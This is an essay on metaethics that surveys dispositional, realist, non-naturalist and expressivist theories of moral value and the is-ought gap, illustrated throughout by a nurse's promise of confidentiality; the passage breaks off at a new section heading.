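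Suppose a nurse has promised to keep quiet about her patient, but tells a friend about him at dinner every Friday. She wants to talk, but wishes she wanted to keep quiet. For Lewis, valuing something means wanting to want it, not just wanting it, so she values keeping her promise even while she breaks it. Keeping it *is* a value if and only if she and people like her would want to want to keep such promises after fully imagining both keeping and breaking them. They would have to imagine the friend's amusement, the patient hearing his own diagnosis from a stranger, and what it is like to be ill among people whose promises can't be trusted. If keeping the promise is a value, it remains one even after ten years, when the nurse no longer minds breaking it, because Lewis's formula concerns what she would want to want if she imagined all this.

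Lewis can therefore explain how people make mistakes about value, whereas dispositionalists about meaning struggled to explain mistakes in addition. He can also describe the ideal conditions without using words like "correct", since imagining something vividly is a psychological matter. His theory reduces facts about value to facts about our psychology.

Getting from a value to an obligation is harder. Suppose the nurse could prevent two colleagues from breaking their promises by breaking her own. If what matters is that people keep promises, she ought to break hers. Lewis would probably have disagreed, because he thought consequentialism, which judges acts by the value of their outcomes, was "all wrong as everyday ethics". Nolan points out that the theory then needs to explain why anyone would be moved by a duty that gets in the way of what she wants to want. He finds a possible answer in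 two letters Lewis wrote in 1991, which distinguish promoting a value in the world from trying to live up to it oneself. The nurse may want to want to keep *her own* word, whatever her colleagues do. That gives the right answer about the colleagues, but it doesn't explain why the patient has the power to release her from her promise.

Lewis's theory probably falls short of realism. He called it "subjectivism with bells and whistles", and by Shafer-Landau's definition it is not realist, since what is valuable depends on attitudes we would take under ideal conditions. It does not imply that whatever we think about value is automatically true. Lewis said it also doesn't quite imply that betrayal would have been a value if we had been disposed to want to want it, though it comes "too close for comfort".

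López de Sa (2006), in *The Case against Evaluative Realism*, traces the difficulty to the word "we". *The Simpsons* is funny because it is disposed to amuse us. Most people would say it would stop being funny if everyone's sense of humour changed completely, so "us" seems to mean whoever is around in the situation under discussion. If "we" works this way in Lewis's formula, betrayal would have been a value among people disposed to value it. If "we" always means people as they actually are, betrayal would still have been bad among those people, and the theory would resemble a realist theory of colour on which red things are those that look red to us as we actually are. López de Sa calls only theories of this second kind realist. He prefers the first reading, and thinks Lewis called himself a realist only in the "cheap" sense that values exist.

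Even people as they actually are may differ. *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value* (Egan 2012) describes this as a recurring problem for such theories. If the nurse would want to want silence but her friend would not, even though she has imagined everything just as fully, there may be nothing that "we" would value. If each is talking only about what she herself would value, they could both be right about the secret, although they seem to contradict each other.

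### Railton's idealised adviser

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, also asks what people would want if they knew more, but he tries to make the answer depend on facts outside their attitudes. He holds that any reality a realist posits must exist regardless of what anyone believes about it, and must affect people in ways that can shape what they think and do.

Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and longs for a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, though he doesn't know it, and milk would make him worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, who is Lonnie with complete knowledge of himself and his surroundings and with faultless reasoning. Lonnie-Plus would want himself to want clear fluids, should he ever be in Lonnie's place. Clear fluids are therefore good for Lonnie. They are good because of the condition of his body and the effects of various drinks on it, not because Lonnie-Plus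 prefers them. These facts also explain Lonnie-Plus's preference, and they can even change what Lonnie wants without his understanding why. For example, Lonnie happens to buy a bottle of 7-Up, feels better, and after several such trips comes to want clear drinks whenever he falls ill abroad.

For Railton, an act or a rule is right, roughly, if it would be rational for someone with full and vivid information to approve of it while giving equal weight to the interests of everyone it might affect. In the case of the concealing nurses, what counts is that a patient may lose his kidneys because nobody mentioned the overdose. The nurses' disposition to reproach a colleague who talks has no authority. Dispositions matter as part of the facts about what would harm or help people.

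Railton thinks wrongness in this sense can explain events. When an institution disregards a group's interests, discontent may build up, lowering morale and weakening authority, even while everyone still believes the institution is just. On the ward, patients might stop cooperating with their treatment before they suspected anyone of dishonesty. Such discontent sometimes moves a society towards fairer norms. Railton doesn't claim that it usually does, and he mentions that plantation slavery in the New World arose late in history and lasted for hundreds of years. Patients are an especially weak example of his mechanism, because they are scattered, ill and often leave within a week.

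Someone could accept all these explanations and still refuse to call what they describe "wrongness". Perhaps ignored interests explain the discontent, and the word "wrongness" adds nothing to the explanation. Railton compares moral facts to an atom's valence, which chemists still use to explain how elements combine even though physics explains valence. This is a fair answer to the charge that moral facts explain nothing. It doesn't show that giving equal weight to everyone's interests is what makes an act right, and Railton acknowledges that his argument presupposes a particular moral theory.

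Railton also gives up the idea that everyone has a reason to do what is right. He describes a knave who understands that he is unjust and asks, "But what is that to me?" In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989), the symposium where Lewis first presented his theory, Michael Smith distinguished recognising a norm from embracing it. A person may know that etiquette requires a third-person reply to a third-person letter, and have no wish to write one. Railton's knave treats morality the same way. Smith thought moral belief was more closely connected to motivation than this, and Lewis's theory builds a connection to motivation into the concept of value.

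### Jackson's argument from supervenience

Lewis and Railton each say which natural facts they have in mind. In *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998), Frank Jackson argued that moral properties must be natural properties, whichever ones they turn out to be. He started from supervenience, the principle that there can be no moral difference without some other difference. Suikkanen presents the argument in a simplified form, which runs roughly as follows:

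*1. If two possible acts are alike in every natural respect, including their relations to everything else, then either both are right or neither is.*
*2. Describe every possible right act completely in natural terms, and call the descriptions D1, D2 and so on.*
*3. Every possible right act is then D1 or D2 or one of the others, and no other possible act is.*
*4. If two properties belong to exactly the same things in every possible situation, they are one and the same property.*
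*5. So being right is the natural property of being D1 or D2 or one of the others.*

Almost everyone accepts the first premise. It would be absurd to say that two nurses kept the same promise in exactly the same circumstances, with the same results, but that only one acted rightly. The third line follows because a wrong act that fitted D1 would be exactly like a right one.

Jackson's own version compares whole possible worlds instead of single acts. Williamson (2001), in *Ethics, supervenience and Ramsey sentences*, objects that this weaker form of supervenience does not yield the conclusion, and that the stronger forms that do are more doubtful. Most of the debate concerns the fourth line. A triangle has three equal sides if and only if it has three equal angles, yet having equal sides and having equal angles seem to be different properties. Jackson and Pettit (1995), in *Comments On Van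 Roojen*, reply that such examples show a difference between concepts, whereas they use "property" to mean a way things might be. They offered their own version of the argument as a very strong case, not a proof.

Suikkanen thinks the dispute needs a general test of identity. If rightness and the long natural property are one property, they must share all their features, in the sense that being a colour is a feature of redness. A non-naturalist will claim that rightness has some feature the natural property lacks. To rule this out, Jackson's defenders need either a controversial theory of what properties are or an assumption that already favours their conclusion. Suikkanen concludes that the argument by itself puts no additional pressure on non-naturalists. This seems right, though they still have to explain why moral differences always come with natural ones.

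Jackson's descriptions would include facts about how people do respond and how they would respond in other circumstances. Whether the nurse acts rightly may therefore depend partly on how the patient would feel if he found out. But the property of being right would cover every possible right act, so it could not be identical with one nurse's tendency to keep quiet.

### Moore's open question

G. E. Moore argued in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that no definition of "good" in natural terms could succeed. If "good" meant "pleasant", then asking whether something pleasant is good would be like asking whether something pleasant is pleasant. But the first question is plainly open, since someone can ask it without being confused. Moore made the same objection to the suggestion that to be good is to be what we desire to desire, because one can still sensibly ask whether it is good to desire to desire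 a thing. The same question arises for Lewis's more elaborate formula. Even if the nurse established that, having imagined everything, she would want to want to keep silent, she could still wonder whether silence was good.

As Jackson and Pettit note, Moore took goodness to be a property of things that happen in this world. But he denied that "good" ascribes the same property as any combination of non-moral words.

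Naturalists usually answer the open question argument with the example of water. Before anyone knew chemistry, a person could have granted that a glass contained water and still wondered whether it contained H₂O. The question was open because the two expressions differ in meaning, yet water is H₂O. Similarly, "right" might refer to a natural property even if it differs in meaning from every naturalistic expression. This reply helps Railton, who doesn't claim to report what people mean by "right". Lewis offers an analysis of the concept, so he must reply instead that a correct analysis can be far from obvious. That is plausible enough, because competent speakers often fail to define words they use correctly.

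Derek Parfit rejected the comparison with water. In *On What Matters* (2011), he argued that scientists can make discoveries of this kind only when the concept involved allows for them. People thought of heat as whatever caused certain effects, and physicists discovered that it was molecular motion. But heat could not have turned out to be a shade of blue. Parfit thought the fact that the nurse ought to keep silent and the fact that silence would best satisfy someone's informed desires are likewise too different to be the same fact. He also held that no strange part of reality makes moral truths true, so Suikkanen's picture of God adding moral properties does not fit his view.

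Parfit's appeal to the difference between normative and natural facts seems convincing when one compares "This would hurt him" with "I must not do this". Yet people have also found it incredible that heat was motion or that a living thing was made of chemicals. Parfit's claim depends on our knowing enough about normative concepts to see that they exclude natural facts, and naturalists think he overestimates what we know.

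### Moral Twin Earth

If "right" refers to a natural property as "water" does, something must connect the word to that property. Richard Boyd proposed that the connection is causal. Over time, facts about what meets human needs influence what people call good, much as samples in rivers and lakes influence what they call water. Starting in 1991, Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons argued against this proposal using a variation on a thought experiment by Hilary Putnam.

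Putnam imagined a Twin Earth where the liquid in rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. People there also call it "water". Most philosophers agree that their word refers to a different liquid, so a visitor from Earth who says "Water is H₂O" does not contradict a local chemist who says "Water isn't H₂O".

On Horgan and Timmons's Moral Twin Earth, people use "right" and "wrong" as we do, to guide their conduct and to praise and blame one another. But suppose facts about the consequences of acts regulate our use of these words, while facts about which acts break certain rules regulate theirs, perhaps because they feel guilt more readily and sympathy less. A visitor from Earth says it is right for a nurse to warn a patient's wife about his infection, and a local says it isn't, because the nurse promised not to. If "right" works like "water", both could be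 speaking truly about different properties. But they seem to disagree about what the nurse should do, so Horgan and Timmons conclude that "right" does not work like "water".

A naturalist can give up the causal account and say that the word refers to whatever best fits its role in guiding conduct and assigning blame. The role is the same on both planets, so the two speakers are talking about the same thing and at least one of them is wrong. The naturalist then has to explain what makes one property fit the role better than another. Some naturalists say that certain properties are more natural than others and that words therefore tend to refer to them, as Lewis said of addition. This is easier to believe about addition than about morality, because neither consequences nor rules are obviously the more natural basis for morality.

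Another reply is that people can disagree even when they mean different things by a word. Two doctors with different criteria for "dead" may be disagreeing about which patients to keep on a ventilator. This weakens the inference from disagreement to shared meaning, but the naturalist then has to explain what the visitor and the local disagree about if not a moral fact. Lewis's theory has the same difficulty if the two populations would not want to want the same things. López de Sa uses variants of the story to support his changeable version of Lewis's theory, which shows how much the argument depends on what people find it natural to say about the case.

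### Enoch's argument from deliberation

Non-naturalists avoid Moral Twin Earth's challenge to causal theories, but they need some positive reason to believe in facts that explain nothing in science. David Enoch, who agrees with Parfit that normative facts are too different from natural ones to be identical with them, offered such a reason in *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011). Physicists believe in electrons, which nobody has seen, because their best explanations require them. Enoch argues that we are equally entitled to believe in whatever deliberation requires.

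When the nurse decides whether to tell her patient's wife about the infection, she is trying to find out which choice there is more reason to make, and she assumes she could get this wrong. She isn't trying to predict what she will do, and she may already know what she most wants. If she thought there was no answer to find, she might as well toss a coin. Enoch adds that people can't give up deliberating the way they could give up astrology. Since deliberation is unavoidable and commits us to normative truths, he concludes that we are justified in believing in them.

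An obvious objection to Enoch's argument is that needing a belief doesn't make it true. A sailor adrift on a raft may need to believe that rescue is coming even if it isn't. Enoch replies that our need for explanations likewise doesn't guarantee that the world is intelligible or that the best explanation is true. If usefulness for explaining can still justify belief in electrons, he thinks critics must say why usefulness for deliberating cannot justify belief in reasons. They can answer that a bad explanation tends to lead to failed predictions, whereas deliberation has no comparable check.

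A more serious worry is that deliberation may need less than Enoch supposes. The nurse might be asking what she would want herself to do if she knew and imagined everything, and she could get that wrong too. Enoch would say that this isn't her question, because she wants to know what to do, not what an idealised version of herself would want. But that reply assumes the two are different, which a naturalist rejects. The argument also supports only normative truths in general, so Enoch needs further arguments for moral ones.

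Supervenience remains awkward for non-naturalists. If rightness is wholly distinct from natural properties, the two should be able to vary independently, but they never do. McPherson, in *Ethical Non-naturalism and the Metaphysics of Supervenience*, concludes that non-naturalists have few attractive ways of explaining this. Others keep the view and accept that they must explain supervenience. *Naturalism and Normativity* argues that normative facts are of their own kind but still supervene on descriptive ones, and suggests that Jackson's conception of properties is unsuitable for discussing normativity. A non-naturalist could treat it as a basic moral truth that acts of certain natural kinds are wrong wherever they occur. This would connect the two kinds of fact, but nothing further would explain why the connection is necessary.

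### Street's evolutionary argument

Sharon Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) raises the question of how anyone could know mind-independent moral facts. Natural selection has strongly influenced what people are disposed to value. Nearly everyone thinks that parents have special reasons to look after their children and that favours should be returned, and creatures with these tendencies left more descendants. If humans had evolved more like lions, males might have felt they had reason to kill infants fathered by others.

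Street thinks realists must choose between two unsatisfactory accounts of how natural selection relates to moral truth. If there was no relation, it would be a remarkable coincidence for our moral beliefs to be mostly true, like reaching Bermuda by letting the wind and tides steer the boat. If there was a relation, the realist has to hold that grasping moral truths helped our ancestors to survive. But biologists can explain our moral tendencies more simply, since caring for children and returning favours made people more likely to reproduce, whether or not they ought to have done either.

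Enoch tries to connect our moral beliefs to moral truths without requiring the truths to influence anybody. If survival is usually good, and selection disposes us to value what helps us survive, then many of our beliefs about what is good will be true, although neither the beliefs nor the truths cause the other. Street objects that she has already called into question the origins of the belief that survival is good. Realists answer that nobody can defend the senses without relying on them either. The comparison is imperfect because there is a detailed account of how a tree causes someone to see it, and Enoch has no similar account of how goodness affects us.

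Naturalists like Railton can explain how the relevant facts affect people, since dehydration made Lonnie ill and recovering changed his desires. Street argues that a naturalist realist still has to decide which natural facts are the moral ones, and relies on evolved judgments to do so. How far her argument reaches is debatable, because selection easily explains partiality towards one's family but much less clearly explains the judgment that a stranger's kidneys matter as much as one's own child's. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argued in 2012 that such impartial judgments are products of reason and survive Street's challenge.

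Lewis's theory largely escapes the dilemma. If values depend on what we are disposed to want to want, it is no coincidence that we often know what they are, however evolution has shaped our wants. Street concludes that value depends on evaluative attitudes, and in later work she accepts that a perfectly coherent person who enjoyed cruelty could have good reason to be cruel. By the same reasoning, a nurse who imagined everything involved in humiliating her patient and still wanted to want to do it might not be mistaken about what she had reason to do. Realists think she would be mistaken, so most would rather look for another answer to Street than accept her conclusion.

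## Expressivism: the view that moral claims do not describe

Moral realists have to explain how anyone could know moral facts and how those facts relate to natural ones. Expressivists think these problems arise from a mistake about language. On their view, someone who says "The nurse must keep silent" is expressing a state of mind, such as approval of her silence, rather than describing the nurse, her promise or anything else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* (2013) contrasts such views with error theory. Both deny that there are moral properties, but error theorists conclude that moral claims are false, while non-cognitivists, including expressivists, think that moral claims do not attribute properties at all.

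"The nurse accepts that she must keep silent" describes the nurse's state of mind. A psychologist with no opinion about promises could say it, and so could a colleague who thinks promises to patients are silly. Both would be ascribing a norm to the nurse, whereas someone who says "She must keep silent" is endorsing that norm. Ordinary language can hide the difference. A newcomer to the ward where staff conceal medication errors may say "You mustn't tell patients here" and mean only that her colleagues accept such a rule.

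Expressivists therefore ask what it is to *think* that the nurse must keep silent, rather than what the world is like if she must. Seth Yalcin (2022) calls this move "psychological ascent" in *Modeling with Hyperplans*.

### Accepting a norm

Early expressivists connected moral language with emotion. According to *What is the Frege-Geach Problem?* (2008), they disagreed about whether moral sentences arouse emotions in the listener or express the speaker's own. In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), the philosopher Allan Gibbard proposed a more complicated state of mind, which he called accepting a norm.

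People often discuss situations they are not in, such as what a nurse should do if a journalist rings. Gibbard thinks humans evolved this habit because it helps them coordinate, which it could do only if the discussion influenced how they later acted. He calls this influence normative governance. A person who accepts a norm also tends to avow it in open discussion, where others press her to be consistent. For Gibbard, accepting a norm is being in whatever state of mind produces both the tendency to act on it and the tendency to avow it.

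A person can follow a norm without accepting it in this sense. For example, people in conversation stand a certain distance apart, though most have never noticed it. Gibbard also discussed Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which many volunteers kept giving what they believed were painful electric shocks because a scientist told them to. They accepted that they should not hurt people, but a habit of cooperation was stronger. The nurse who tells a friend about her patient on Fridays may be similar. If she argues sincerely for confidentiality and resolves every Saturday to do better, she accepts a rule without exceptions, although her behaviour fits a narrower one.

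Sinnott-Armstrong (1993), in *Some Problems for Gibbard's Norm-Expressivism*, doubts that accepting a norm always involves motivation. He could conclude that he is morally required to report his betting income to the tax authorities, yet have no motivation to do so. If acceptance requires motivation, Gibbard has to deny that Sinnott-Armstrong believes what he seems to believe. If acceptance requires only avowal, the theory loses its connection with action, and a realist could agree with it. Avowal is also not enough for acceptance, because students often defend extreme views just to see whether they can.

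Gibbard once held that a person who acts against what she thinks she ought to do has quickly changed her mind. In *Concepts of Concepts as Normative*, Gibbard (2009) no longer insists on this. He claims that believing one ought to do something involves a strong tendency to do it, and that believing this while deciding otherwise is contradictory. Since people can contradict themselves, the nurse can believe on Friday that she ought to keep quiet and still talk. This is more plausible, but Gibbard regards the charge of contradiction as itself normative, so his link between moral belief and action is now partly a norm about how they ought to fit together.

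A personal rule also differs from a moral requirement. A nurse who has sworn off alcohol may not think that other people must do the same. Gibbard explains the difference by saying that people who treat a norm as a requirement also accept a higher-order norm that requires everyone to accept it. Sinnott-Armstrong replies that someone might regard the higher-order norm as optional too, and that adding a third norm to exclude this would raise the same problem again.

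### Pairs of worlds and norms

A person's view of what the nurse must do usually depends on both that person's norms and their beliefs about the facts. Gibbard therefore models the content of a moral claim as a set of pairs (w, n), where w is a possible world, a complete way the facts might be, and n is a complete system of norms, which settles what is forbidden and permitted in every situation. Accepting a claim means ruling out all the pairs outside its set.

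Take Dr Lind's request for the record again, which the nurse's promise allows her to grant only if he is treating the patient. Consider just two worlds and two systems of norms:

| | n1: people must keep their promises | n2: any doctor may see any record |
|---|---|---|
| w1: Dr Lind is treating the patient | She may show him the record. | She may show him the record. |
| w2: Dr Lind has left the case | She must refuse. | She may show him the record. |

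Three claims then have these contents:

*"Dr Lind has left the case": {(w2, n1), (w2, n2)}*
*"People must keep their promises": {(w1, n1), (w2, n1)}*
*"The nurse must refuse Dr Lind": {(w2, n1)}*

A porter who accepts n1 but doesn't know whether Dr Lind has left the case is undecided about what the nurse must do. When he hears that Dr Lind has left, he rules out w1 and concludes that the nurse must refuse, although his norms haven't changed. A colleague who accepts n2 can agree with him about everything Dr Lind has done and still think the nurse may show the record.

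In *Thinking How to Live* (2003), Gibbard replaced systems of norms with "hyperplans". A hyperplan settles which options to permit and which to reject in every situation anyone could be in. The porter's judgment about the nurse becomes a plan for the hypothetical case in which he is about to be in exactly her position. In his reply to Yalcin and other commentators, Gibbard admits that the word "plan" can mislead, because a nurse may permit herself either tea or coffee and then pick tea without thinking that she ought to have it. He now prefers to speak of what people permit, forbid or require of themselves.

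The theory also offers an explanation of supervenience. Schroeter and Schroeter set out the argument in *Is Gibbard a Realist?* (2005). People can follow a plan only if it describes situations in factual terms, so no plan can treat two situations differently unless they differ factually. Every hyperplan therefore respects supervenience, and so must anyone who plans consistently. Gibbard thus uses the nature of plans to derive a connection that non-naturalists struggle to explain.

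### The Frege-Geach problem

In 1965 the British philosopher Peter Geach pressed an objection, based on a point of Gottlob Frege's, that has occupied expressivists ever since. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embedding Problem Response Strategies*, attempts to answer it have produced most of the recent innovations in non-cognitivism. Consider this argument:

*1. Breaking a promise is wrong.*
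*2. If breaking a promise is wrong, then getting someone else to break a promise is wrong.*
*3. So getting someone else to break a promise is wrong.*

The argument is plainly valid. But Schroeder (2012), in *Frege–Geach problem*, writes that for A. J. Ayer, an early expressivist, "wrong" works more like "dammit" than like "common". The first line would then mean something like "Dammit, breaking a promise!" A person who asserts the second line is not cursing anything, and may even think promises don't matter. If "wrong" expresses disapproval in the first line and does something else in the second, the argument is no better than one that switches between two meanings of "bank". Comparing moral claims to commands doesn't help, because a command cannot follow "if". We can say "If he's asleep, be quiet" but not "If be quiet, he's asleep".

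Gibbard's model gives "wrong" the same role in both premises. The first rules out every pair in which breaking a promise is not wrong. The second rules out every pair in which breaking a promise is wrong but getting someone else to break one is not. In all the remaining pairs, getting someone else to break a promise is wrong. Someone who accepted both premises and denied the conclusion would have ruled out every pair.

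Sinnott-Armstrong accepts this explanation but points out that it isn't distinctively expressivist. One could model causal claims as sets of pairs of causal laws and non-causal states, explain their logic in the same way, and still think that causes are real. Gibbard's account of accepting a norm is what makes his theory expressivist, and the pairs don't contribute to that.

The pairs also do not explain what is wrong with ruling all of them out. A realist can say that inconsistent claims cannot all be true. In 1990 Gibbard denied that moral claims were true or false, so he gave a practical answer instead. He argued that people who contradict themselves cannot expect others to take them seriously, and so lose the benefits of discussion. Sinnott-Armstrong objects that something would be wrong with inconsistent views even if others kept talking to the person who held them. Listeners may not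 notice a contradiction, and nobody stops talking to his boss because her views are inconsistent.

Negation causes a related difficulty. A nurse who has never considered whether it is wrong to tell a patient's sister about his operation doesn't think it is wrong, but she doesn't think it is *not* wrong either. She doesn't disapprove of telling the sister, so lacking disapproval can't be the same as thinking it is not wrong. Expressivists need a further attitude, such as permitting, and a reason why it conflicts with disapproval. Alex Silk observes that everyone has to explain why it is incoherent to believe both that grass is green and that it is not. Expressivists must also explain the conflict between permitting and disapproving, because they deny that moral claims express ordinary beliefs. Gibbard's hyperplans include permission from the start, and he describes permitting oneself an act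 as a step towards deciding what to do. Nicholas Unwin argued in 2001 that Gibbard's logic assumes, without explaining, the difference between permitting something and merely not forbidding it.

Yalcin raises a problem about learning. A nurse thinks she ought to lock her screen because Dr Lind might still be in the building. She then hears that he has gone home, and no longer thinks so. She seems to have learned only a fact. But in Gibbard's model, which represents her views as pairs of a possible world and a set of norms, learning a fact only removes pairs. If every pair required her to lock the screen before, the remaining pairs still do. Yalcin suggests applying norms to everything a person believes, instead of to one possible world at a time. Gibbard is willing to adopt this for a person's judgments about what to do herself, but he thinks her judgments about other people still require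 a model with pairs.

### Blackburn and the right to speak of moral truth

People say that moral claims are true, that they once had mistaken moral views, and that some things would be wrong whatever anyone thought. The philosopher Simon Blackburn tries to show that expressivists are entitled to say all this too, a programme he calls quasi-realism.

"Concealing errors would be wrong even if we all approved of it" sounds like a claim about a fact independent of human minds. Blackburn interprets such claims as moral ones. The speaker imagines a ward where everyone, including himself, approves of concealment. He disapproves of what happens there because concealment harms patients whether or not the staff approve of it. He can therefore deny that anyone's attitude makes concealment wrong, although he expresses an attitude by calling it wrong.

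The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a fast and a slow track to quasi-realism. On the fast track, an expressivist first argues that we may call moral claims true, usually by adopting minimalism, on which calling a claim true is little more than asserting it. The expressivist can then use much of the realist's other language without further argument. On the slow track, the expressivist defends each realist-sounding way of talking separately.

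If the programme succeeds, it is hard to say how Blackburn differs from a realist. David Lewis accused him of make-believe. Lewis argued, as Wolfgang Schwarz quotes him, that anyone who says what the realist says is either a realist or pretending to be one, and Blackburn does not want to be a realist. Blackburn replied that he is not pretending. This seems right, since a person who disapproves of concealment can call it wrong without pretending anything.

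Minimalism creates a more serious difficulty. If truth requires so little, moral claims may simply be true or false in this minimal sense, and there is no need to add that they express attitudes. In *Comrades against Quietism*, Wright (1998) describes Blackburn as trying to stop Wright's own minimalism from absorbing expressivism in this way. Jamie Dreier suggested in 2004 that realists and expressivists still differ in how they explain what it is to *have* a moral belief, because realists mention moral facts or properties while expressivists mention only attitudes and plans. This separates Railton from Gibbard, but it is less clear where it puts Parfit, who thought moral truths needed no part of reality to make them true.

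Gibbard now accepts that there are normative truths. In his reply to commentators, he explains that someone who had decided what to do in every possible situation would agree or disagree with any claim about what people ought to do. But he regrets having called such truths facts, because he thinks doing so can amount to "rhetorical bludgeoning".

Schroeter and Schroeter argue that Gibbard cannot give realists everything they want. They imagine Andy, who plans only to clasp his hands as much as possible and who calls whatever he plans to do "zing". On Gibbard's account, "zing" means "the thing to do" and refers to the same natural property as our phrase, perhaps promoting human flourishing. Yet nothing in Andy's use of the word connects it with flourishing. The objection is convincing about reference, but Gibbard still has a good explanation of disagreement. Andy and his critics disagree because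 no one could carry out both plans in the same situation. This also explains why the visitor to Moral Twin Earth and the local disagree about warning the patient's wife, even if their words refer to different properties.

### Brandom's "should" and "shall"

Brandom also denies that normative vocabulary describes. He wrote in 2018 that normative facts are bound to puzzle philosophers who treat normative concepts like ordinary descriptive ones. But when his scorekeepers say "ought", they express their endorsement of an inference, not a feeling or a plan.

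Brandom (1998) adds in *Action, Norms, and Practical Reasoning* that such an inference can be good even though further information would spoil it. It is reasonable to infer that a dry match will light when struck, but not if the room contains no oxygen. Similarly, "I promised to keep silent, so I shall keep silent" may be a good inference until the nurse learns that the patient is about to infect his wife. Her original inference did not rely on a hidden premise that nobody was in danger.

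Brandom also distinguishes "shall" from "should". The nurse acknowledges a commitment when she says "I shall keep silent", and in a competent agent the acknowledgment normally leads to action. When she says "I should keep silent", she attributes a commitment to herself, much as she might to somebody else. On Fridays she attributes the commitment to herself without acknowledging it. Sinnott-Armstrong's betting income is no problem for Brandom either, since a person can attribute a commitment to himself without being moved by it.

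Brandom's undemanding notion of a fact lets him accept normative facts while denying that normative language describes. Gibbard accepts normative truths, so their disagreement about the word "fact" is largely verbal. They differ more over what "ought" expresses. Gibbard set out to explain the state of mind it expresses in naturalistic terms, whereas Brandom explains what it expresses as an endorsement, which is a commitment and so already normative.

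### Which part of a commitment facts could explain

Expressivists can agree with much of what dispositionalists say about the nurse's psychology. If "She is committed to silence" means that she accepts a norm, it could be true because of how she tends to act, argue and feel. But if it means that she is *bound* to silence, the speaker is endorsing a norm. A nurse who no longer feels guilty about gossiping may have stopped accepting that she must keep her promise. Her colleagues can still say that she is bound by it, because they are endorsing a norm rather than reporting her state of mind.

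Facts could therefore explain why the nurse accepts her commitments, but they would not settle which ones to accept. Even if she knew everything about her own dispositions and the norms of everyone on the ward, she would still have to decide whether to keep silent. In Gibbard's model, she would have identified the right world but could still choose any system of norms. A realist will find this unsatisfying, because a colleague who accepts different norms need not be mistaken about anything except what to do. Gibbard would answer that this is a real disagreement, and that calling it a disagreement about a further fact would not help resolve it.

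Kripke's argument about meaning complicates this division of labour. To report which norm the nurse accepts, a psychologist has to know what the nurse means by "tell no one", and her dispositions may fit several rules. Gibbard explores the idea that claims about meaning are themselves normative. To say that Smith, who forgets to carry, means addition by "plus" is partly to say that he ought to answer 38 when asked for 19 + 19. His dispositions are grounds for this judgment, but he can still be disposed to answer wrongly. Railton (1992), in *Nonfactualism about normative discourse*, had already warned that concepts such as meaning have both explanatory and normative uses, and that Gibbard might not get the distinction between facts and values he wanted. Gibbard later accepted some circularity here, and suggested that expressivists and non-naturalists could reach equivalent positions. If he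 is right about meaning, even the psychologist's report that the nurse accepts a rule of silence depends on a judgment about how she ought to use her words.

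## Whether an "ought" can be derived from an "is"

In Gibbard's model, somebody who knows every fact about the ward can still accept any system of norms. If a valid argument led from those facts to what the nurse ought to do, anyone who accepted the facts and rejected the conclusion would contradict herself, and the model would be wrong. Expressivists therefore need the is-ought gap, and so do non-naturalists. Pigden (1989) argues in *Logic and the Autonomy of Ethics* that if moral facts are of a wholly separate kind, then on some plausible assumptions nobody can logically derive them from natural facts. A successful derivation would therefore make naturalism probable.

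Railton and the dispositionalists depend much less on the gap between "is" and "ought". They say what rightness or commitment consists in, and two descriptions can fit the same fact even if neither logically follows from the other. Habermas needs at least the claim that facts alone never establish a norm, because otherwise people could find out whether a norm was right without consulting anyone it affects. Brandom is harder to place because he thinks many inferences are good even though their logical form does not make them valid.

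### Prior's dilemma

The New Zealand logician Arthur Prior defended the gap in a book of 1949. He argued that a valid inference only brings out what its premises already contain. From "God commands me to do this", for example, it does not follow that I ought to do it, unless one adds that I ought to do whatever God commands, and that is a moral principle. Eleven years later he changed his mind. Prior (1960), in *The autonomy of ethics*, presented valid arguments that seem to get moral conclusions out of premises with no moral content. Pigden (2025), in a review of *Barriers to Entailment*, a book by the logician Gillian Russell, calls the two best-known ones Tea-Drinker 1 and Tea-Drinker 2. This is Tea-Drinker 1:

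*Tea-drinking is common in England.*
*So tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot.*

And this is Tea-Drinker 2:

*Tea-drinking is not common in England.*
*Tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot.*
*So all New Zealanders ought to be shot.*

Both arguments are valid. If a claim is true, so is any "or" sentence that has it as one of its parts, and if one of two alternatives is false, the other must be true. The two arguments share an "or" sentence, and whether or not that sentence is a moral claim, one of the arguments derives a moral claim from premises that are not moral. If the sentence is a moral claim, Tea-Drinker 1 derives it from a fact about tea. If it isn't, Tea-Drinker 2 derives a moral claim from it and another premise that is not moral.

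Some logicians reject the form of inference in Tea-Drinker 2. Humberstone, in *A Farewell to Fragility*, gives a version of the dilemma that avoids it and assumes instead that the denial of a non-moral claim is also non-moral. Suppose the "or" sentence is non-moral. Then its denial is also non-moral, and that denial entails that it is not the case that all New Zealanders ought to be shot. If this conclusion is moral, a moral claim follows from a non-moral one. If it is non-moral, then so is its denial, which amounts to "All New Zealanders ought to be shot."

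Prior gave other examples. Since no man is over twenty feet tall, there is no man over twenty feet tall who ought to sit in an ordinary chair. And the premise that undertakers are church officers implies that if church officers ought to be reverent, undertakers ought to be too.

Pigden replied in 1989 that Prior's premise, that tea-drinking is common in England, also entails that tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders are hedgehogs. No one thinks this lets us learn about hedgehogs from a premise that doesn't mention them. In each of Prior's arguments, one can replace the moral expression throughout the conclusion with any other expression of the same grammatical type, and the argument stays valid. Pigden therefore restated the is-ought gap as the claim that if a moral word appears in the conclusion of a valid argument but not in the premises, it can always be replaced in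 this way.

Russell points out in *How to Prove Hume's Law* that Pigden's version requires Pigden to deny that "ought" and "permissible" are ever logical words, as "not" and "all" are. Otherwise the logic of obligation supplies counterexamples. Many systems allow the inference from "This is bound to happen, whatever anyone does" to "This is permissible", but the inference becomes invalid if "forbidden" replaces "permissible". Russell thinks that people who say you can't get an "ought" from an "is" have a broader idea of logic in mind than Pigden does.

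### Changing only the norms

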